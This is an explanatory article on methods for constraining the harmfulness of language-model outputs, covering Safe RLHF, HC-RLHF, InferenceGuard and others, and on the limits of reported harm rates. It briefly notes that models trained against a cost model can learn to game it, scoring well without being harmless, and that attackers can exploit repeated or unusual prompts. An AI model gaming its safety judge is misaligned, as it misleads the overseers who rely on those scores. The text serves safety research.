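| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

Safe RLHF keeps the mean cost far below the limit of 0, yet the cost model rates more than 9% of the responses as unsafe. RePO reduces this share to about 4% without losing helpfulness, but still does not meet its own constraint, which requires 0%.

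The two judges disagree by a wide margin and rank Safe RLHF and SACPO in opposite orders. Part of the difference arises because the cost model and GPT-4 judged responses to mostly different test prompts. But Safe RLHF and RePO both train against a cost model, and a language model trained this way can learn to produce text that scores well without being harmless. The last column comes from a judge that was not used in training, so it is better evidence of safety than the column before it.

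### Confidence about the mean, and limits on the tail

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on the mean cost but test whether the trained model meets it. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains a model on the rest under a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the estimated mean cost. It then uses the held-out prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's mean cost. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

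In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. This result puts a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just under the permitted 10%. In a second test, with one trial for each of five limits, Safe RLHF broke the two strictest and HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. For helpfulness, it judged HC-RLHF's response better in 55 cases and worse in 30.

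Estimating the mean reliably does not prevent safety compensation. If model A answers 4,000 test prompts with the same mix of costs as in the example, the 90% upper bound on its mean cost is about −1.9. The model therefore passes, although a quarter of its responses are harmful.

Another problem is that nothing ties a cost score of 0, which the experiments use as the limit, to the boundary between safe and harmful. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompt as in training, but an attacker has good reason to send different ones.

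*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. It requires *first-order stochastic dominance* over a reference model, which means the trained model must not exceed any cost level more often than the reference does. With model B as the reference, model A would fail, because a quarter of model A's responses have a cost above 0 and none of model B's do. The protection depends on the reference. If 2% of the reference model's responses are harmful, up to 2% of the trained model's may be too.

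CVaR can also limit the tail. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that maximises the mean reward of the worst responses to each prompt, so a good answer to one prompt cannot make up for bad answers to another. Among the worst responses to a single prompt, though, better ones can still offset worse ones.

When failures are rare, such methods have few examples to learn from. The method in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) samples low-reward responses more often, so the model gets more training on them.

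*Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a separate limit for each training example during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. A good result on one example therefore cannot make up for a bad result on another, but the limits do not by themselves cover new prompts.

### Tracking a safety budget during writing

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method that adapts Sauté RL to control what a language model writes without changing the model. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026 with "On" added to the start of its title.

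Each response starts with a safety budget, 10 in the experiments. If the next token adds a cost of $c_t$, the remaining budget changes by

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=10.$$

With γ = 0.999, an unused budget grows by only about 14% over 128 tokens. The text already determines *z*, but providing *z* as a separate number means the method doesn't have to reconstruct it.

As in Sauté RL, a penalty replaces the ordinary score, here for helpfulness, once the budget is used up. The search then works in blocks:

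1. Sample 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the language model.
2. Score each one, with the penalty for any that has used up its budget.
3. If none is within budget, sample again, excluding tokens that appeared in the same position in the failed attempts. The experiments allow two rounds in all.
4. Keep the best quarter and extend them in the same way until the responses are complete, then return the best.

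A second version adds a *critic*, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters. It uses the language model's internal state and the remaining budget to predict whether the finished response will be within budget and how helpful it will be. If the predicted chance of staying within budget is 50% or less, the continuation receives the penalty. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five sampled responses to each training prompt.

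The theorem extends a result from Sauté RL to language models. If the penalty is infinite, an optimal policy with a finite expected score stays within budget almost surely. Most of the paper's theory shows that a policy based on the language model's internal state can be optimal for the original text problem.

Ji and colleagues describe the result as safety "with a probability approaching one", which is weaker than "almost surely". The difference matters because the theorem is about an ideal policy, while the experiments measure what a limited search finds.

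### What the search achieved

Ji and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF. The table includes an ordinary beam search for comparison. Like the method, it extends the best continuations block by block and tracks the budget, but it has no critic and makes no second attempt.

| Language model | Method | Responses within budget | Mean helpfulness score | Seconds per response |
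|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | No search | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Beam search with budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver-v3 | No search | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver-v3 | Beam search with budget | 97.4% | 10.31 | 39 |
| Beaver-v3 | InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

For Alpaca-7B, 9% of responses, or about 300 on the 3,400 test prompts, exceeded a budget that the theorem's ideal policy would never exceed.

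The limited search is the most likely reason. If each sample has a 1% chance of containing a safe continuation, 256 independent samples include none 8% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, they include none 77% of the time. Beaver-v3 produces safe text much more often, so its samples usually include a safe continuation. The critic can also be wrong, and a continuation counts as safe even if the critic's estimate of its chance of staying within budget is only 51%.

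The finite penalty matters most when every candidate is over budget. An infinite penalty would rule out every response, but with a finite one the algorithm continues after the last round and returns one of the unsafe candidates. They all have the same penalty, so the score does not favour the least harmful. Returning a fixed refusal in these cases would keep the response within budget whenever the cost model rates it as within budget, but would make the system less helpful.

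Errors in the learned cost model cannot account for the 9%, because the experiments use the same model to guide the search and to judge the result. These errors are an additional risk that the safety rates do not measure, and searching over many candidates can increase it. Suppose all 128 candidates are harmful and the cost model wrongly accepts each with a probability of 5%. If the errors are independent, at least one harmful candidate passes 99.9% of the time, and the search selects one that passed. Real errors are probably correlated, since the candidates resemble one another, but searching more candidates still raises the chance of accepting a harmful one. The 100% for Beaver-v3 therefore means that the cost model scored no response in the test as over budget.

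The theorem also assumes that costs are never negative, yet the paper reports negative average costs for most methods. If the search subtracts negative scores from the budget, harmless sentences increase the budget and can offset a harmful passage in the same response.

InferenceGuard raised the helpfulness score compared with no search, because it also selects for helpfulness. Beam search is a fairer comparison. Relative to beam search, the additional safety lowered Alpaca-7B's score from 8.29 to 6.81 but made almost no difference to Beaver-v3's. With InferenceGuard, a response took about 65 times as long as normal for Alpaca-7B and about 32 times for Beaver-v3.

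### Other limits during generation

A budget is easier to enforce when the program can calculate the cost exactly. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, compares the language model with a safer one. The cost of a step is the largest logarithm, over all possible next tokens, of the ratio between the token's probability in the final system and its probability under the safer model. The method keeps the sum of these costs within a budget *K* for every text. It follows that

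$$p(\text{text})\ \le\ e^{K}\,p_{\text{safe}}(\text{text}).$$

With *K* = 3, the combined system is at most about 20 times as likely as the safer model to produce any given text. If the safer model would reproduce a protected passage once in a billion responses, the combined system would do so at most about 20 times in a billion. This guarantee needs no cost model, but it only limits the probability of an unwanted text and doesn't rule the text out. It is also useful only if the safer model rarely produces that text.

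*C-SafeGen* (2026) splits a response into separate claims and checks each with a guardrail model, another learned judge. If a claim fails, the program generates it again. One setting trades speed for strictness, ranging from 0 (ordinary generation) to 1 (full enforcement). Because each claim must pass separately, a harmless claim cannot offset a harmful one.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the language model unchanged, but it builds on Safe RLHF's limit on mean cost. So imposing a constraint during generation instead of training does not by itself make it apply to each response.

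### Reading a published rate of harmful responses

The 2.45% rate of harmful responses that Dai and colleagues report is an average over prompts they chose. They wrote some for the 14 categories of harm, took some from public datasets, and got others from *red-teaming*, in which researchers try to provoke harmful responses. If each category had the same number of prompts, the same average could mean that 34% of responses were harmful in one category and none were in the other 13.

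The rate of harmful responses in everyday use depends on what people ask. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 2.45% of dangerous prompts and never to others. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, about one response in 41,000 is harmful. But if a particular prompt has a 2.45% chance of producing a harmful response each time, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one.

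Very low rates are also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that the rate of harmful responses is no higher than one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 responses with no harmful ones among them. The judge must also reliably catch the few harmful responses that occur, and the cost models described above err in at least 4% of cases.

Even when a rate of harmful responses is confirmed, their number depends on how many responses the system gives. At a hypothetical rate of 1 in 100,000, a billion responses would include 10,000 harmful ones. Like a chance constraint, the rate measures how often breaches occur but not how severe they are, so those 10,000 could be mild insults or usable instructions for a weapon.
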